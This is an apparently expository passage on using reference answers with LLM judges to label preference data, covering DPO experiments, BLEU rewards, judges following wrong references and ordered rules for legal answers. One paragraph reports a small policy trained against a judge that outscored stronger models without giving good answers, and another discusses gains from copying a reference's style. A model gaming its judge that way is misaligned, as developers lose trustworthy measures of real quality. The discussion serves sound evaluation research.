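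A reference answer can still help a strong current judge a lot when the judge has no way to check the facts itself. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers depended on statistics from a research corpus. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right verdict 99.4% of the time with the reference answer and 84.9% without it. Without the reference, it rejected 30.7% of the correct answers.

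### From references to preference pairs

Shi and colleagues then used the method to train two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, answered 60,000 varied prompts, at a cost of about $40.
2. The small model learned to imitate those answers through supervised fine-tuning.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote five new responses to each prompt.
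4. The same model compared all ten pairs of responses, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as the reference.
5. The response with the best average result became the chosen one and the response with the worst became the rejected one, and DPO trained the model on these pairs.

The policy wrote both responses in every pair, so authorship can't predict the label the way it can when the reference itself is the chosen response. The judge also had outside information about every prompt, unlike the judge in a self-rewarding loop. But ten comparisons per prompt allow only one presentation order for each pair, so the procedure can't check for position bias by swapping the responses.

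The table compares this method with other ways of labelling the pairs. AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length. ROUGE measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| *Then DPO, with labels from:* | | | | |
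| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| The model itself, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| The model itself, with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge a reference improved all four scores, though the 2.3-point gain for Qwen on Arena-Hard could be noise. The resulting labels worked about as well as ArmoRM's for Llama and slightly better for Qwen. That is a good result for an 8-billion-parameter model judging its own outputs, but ArmoRM dates from 2024, and newer reward models might do better.

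The references helped more as examples to imitate than as an aid to judging. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 28.9 points from imitating them and another 13.6 from judging its own responses without them. Using the references in the judging added 5.6.

### Weaker references

To find out whether the method needs a reference from such a strong model, the researchers repeated the Llama experiment with answers from GPT-4o-mini.

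| Training | AlpacaEval, DeepSeek-V3 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o-mini | Arena-Hard, DeepSeek-V3 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 41.7 |
| Self-judging with reference | 73.1 | 44.4 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that reference-guided judging helps even with weaker references. The direction of the results supports this, but the sizes are odd. The weaker references added only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but 16.6 on Arena-Hard, where they added more than three times as much as the better ones. GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard, and it may have favoured a policy whose labels reflected the preferences of a closely related model. Variation between training runs is another possible explanation.

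In a test of judging alone, references from a much weaker model barely helped a strong judge. Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.2% without references, 83.4% with references from the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o.

### Maths and code against creative tasks

References substantially improved both policies on the benchmark's coding and maths prompts. On creative prompts, they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a judge needs more thorough training to use a reference well on open-ended tasks. A simpler explanation is that a good reference for a maths problem contains the answer. Any competent response to the railcard problem should end in £48, so a judge can check responses against the reference, but a good poem about an optimistic goldfish need not resemble the reference poem.

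*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) independently tested newer judges and found a similar pattern. It compared verdicts on long documents with expert labels, using eight judge configurations that included GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6. On tasks that had references, showing them to the judges raised average accuracy from 52.6% to 58.7%. About three-quarters of that gain came from one task, deciding whether the final answer to a problem was correct, where accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. On realistic research reports, accuracy went from 41.8% to 42.1%. The researchers couldn't test references on creative writing because no appropriate reference answers existed.

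Judging against a reference answer seems to help most on prompts that have a checkable answer, but a developer who already has that answer might be able to use a verifier instead. The method should still be useful for questions with definite facts but no fixed answer format, such as whether meat belongs in a compost heap.

### Better answers, or answers more like the reference

GPT-4 models judged both benchmarks in the training experiments, so the final scores have the weaknesses of LLM judges. For example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a small policy trained against a judge could outscore much stronger models on part of Arena-Hard's second version without giving good answers.

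DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references, scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a policy that became more like it in tone and layout would probably score higher on both, even if its answers were no more accurate. RefEval encourages this because the judge assesses how closely each response matches the reference. The policies trained without references in the judging had also imitated DeepSeek-V3 first, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the extra 5.6 points on AlpacaEval came from better facts or from more of DeepSeek-V3's style. One could test this by reducing each reference to a plain list of facts before showing it to the judge. If most of the gain remained, style would be a poor explanation.

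Using a single reference can also lead a judge to penalise a good answer that takes a different approach. Suppose the reference describes a hot compost heap, which needs careful layering and weekly turning. A response that recommends piling everything up and waiting a year may suit a beginner better, but under RefEval's instructions it loses credit both for matching the reference less closely and for including advice the reference lacks.

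Using several references helps a little. When judges voted on each pair using references from different models, Shi and colleagues measured 81.4% accuracy with one reference, 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. Extra references wouldn't help the answer describing a slow heap if all five described hot composting.

References also made the 11 judges agree with one another more often, up from 76.6% of pairs to 81.4%. Some of this increase is probably real improvement, since accuracy rose too. But a mistaken reference can lead all the judges to the same wrong verdict.

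### When the judge and the reference disagree

A judge may also ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference anyway. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Asking the judges to reason step by step, or giving them more detailed instructions, didn't solve the problem.

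For preference data, GPT-4o's failure to follow absurd references is partly a safeguard, because it keeps their errors out of the labels. A judge that follows references as closely as GPT-5 benefits more from good ones but also copies the mistakes in bad ones, so checking the references matters more.

In the opposite case, a correct reference contradicts a judge's own wrong answer. Results from Lee and colleagues are reassuring here, though they don't present them that way. When a judge's answer to a question differed from the original reference, it graded about as accurately against that reference as against its own answer. A judge that would answer £24 for the cost of the four tickets may therefore accept £48 when the reference gives that figure. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) likewise found that judges could accurately grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, with no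 significant sign that they favoured their own answers. Both studies used questions with factual answers, so neither shows how a judge would treat a reference on something like compost advice.

### Scoring by word overlap

A developer can also compare responses with a reference without using a judge. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU, an old measure of translation quality. It takes the shares $p_1$ to $p_4$ of a response's one-word to four-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and combines them:

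$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor $B$ lowers the score of a response that is shorter than the reference. For example, if the reference is "Mix two parts dry leaves with one part kitchen scraps," $B$ lowers the score of the response "Mix two parts dry leaves."

| Response | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix two parts dry leaves with one part food waste. | 8/10 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 |
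| Mix two parts kitchen scraps with one part dry leaves. | 10/10 | 6/9 | 2/8 | 0/7 |
| Use twice as much dry material as food waste. | 1/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 |

The first response scores 0.76. The other two score zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. Chang and colleagues smooth out such zeros in practice, and the second response would then score higher than the third, even though the second has the proportions backwards and the third is correct.

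BLEU predicted human preferences surprisingly well on about 900 votes from Chatbot Arena. With five model-written references per prompt, it agreed with 74.2% of the votes, compared with 76.7% and 77.6% for two Skywork reward models and 65.1% for always picking the longer response. Good responses to ordinary questions often share a format, key terms and figures with the references, which raises their BLEU scores. BLEU did poorly on maths, where equivalent answers can look quite different. The references also had to be good and of a suitable length. With a single reference per prompt, agreement was above 72% when the best models wrote it and 60.9% when a tiny Qwen model did. It was 69.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose references were far longer than the responses being compared.

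The researchers then trained policies with reinforcement learning, using BLEU as the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on four chat benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU, 45.9 with a reward model, and 40.0 with imitation of the references. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, imitation did best, scoring 33.2, compared with 32.2 for BLEU and 31.6 for the reward model.

Chang and colleagues also report that people found the BLEU-trained Qwen model's answers as good as those of the model trained with a reward model. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other did so in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5%, so this is weak evidence that the two models are equally good.

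Word overlap looks much worse in the DPO results, where Llama reached only 56.4 on AlpacaEval with ROUGE labels, compared with 73.9 with ArmoRM's. This is probably because those policies had already learned to imitate the references. Once every response resembles the reference, differences in wording are a weak sign of quality. Overlap takes very little compute, so it may be worth trying on a policy that hasn't yet learned from the references, but it is a poor substitute for a judge once the policy has.

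### Ordered rules for legal answers

Another approach keeps the judge but doesn't let it give an overall verdict. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each with a supporting passage and a reference answer. For each question, they assembled six sets of legal passages, three of which included the supporting passage. Four models answered from each set, which gave 2,400 responses.

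An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses one at a time. A fixed rule then compared two responses to the same question and passages by asking, in this order:

1. Did the response attempt an answer?
2. Do the passages support what it says?
3. Is it correct, according to the reference answer?
4. Does it include the essential conditions and exceptions?

The first question on which two responses differ decides the label, and the rule drops pairs that tie on every question. If the supporting passage is missing, only the first question counts, and the response that declines to answer wins. The 3,600 possible comparisons produced 1,220 pairs.

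The rule gives every label a stated reason, which makes the dataset easier to audit than one built from overall verdicts. But the order of the questions is a value judgement. A response that is fully supported by the passages but reaches the wrong conclusion beats a correct and complete response with one unsupported detail. A developer who cares more about correctness would call that a label error. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that other rules would make different trade-offs.

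The labels hardly depended on which model answered the four questions. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs with other LLM judges, 91.7% kept the same direction and 1.2% reversed. However, no legal expert checked the labels, and the judges could all make the same legal errors.

Clear rules also didn't prevent length from often predicting the label, since a refusal is usually much shorter than an attempted answer, and this gave the model a shortcut. The researchers used DPO to train Ministral-8B to rank legal responses, and its accuracy rose only from 59.3% to 61.9% on the original pairs. After they rewrote responses to balance the lengths, it reached 81.8%, and adding general pairs about the use of retrieved text brought it to 84.9%. They measured only how well the model ranked responses, not whether it wrote better legal answers.
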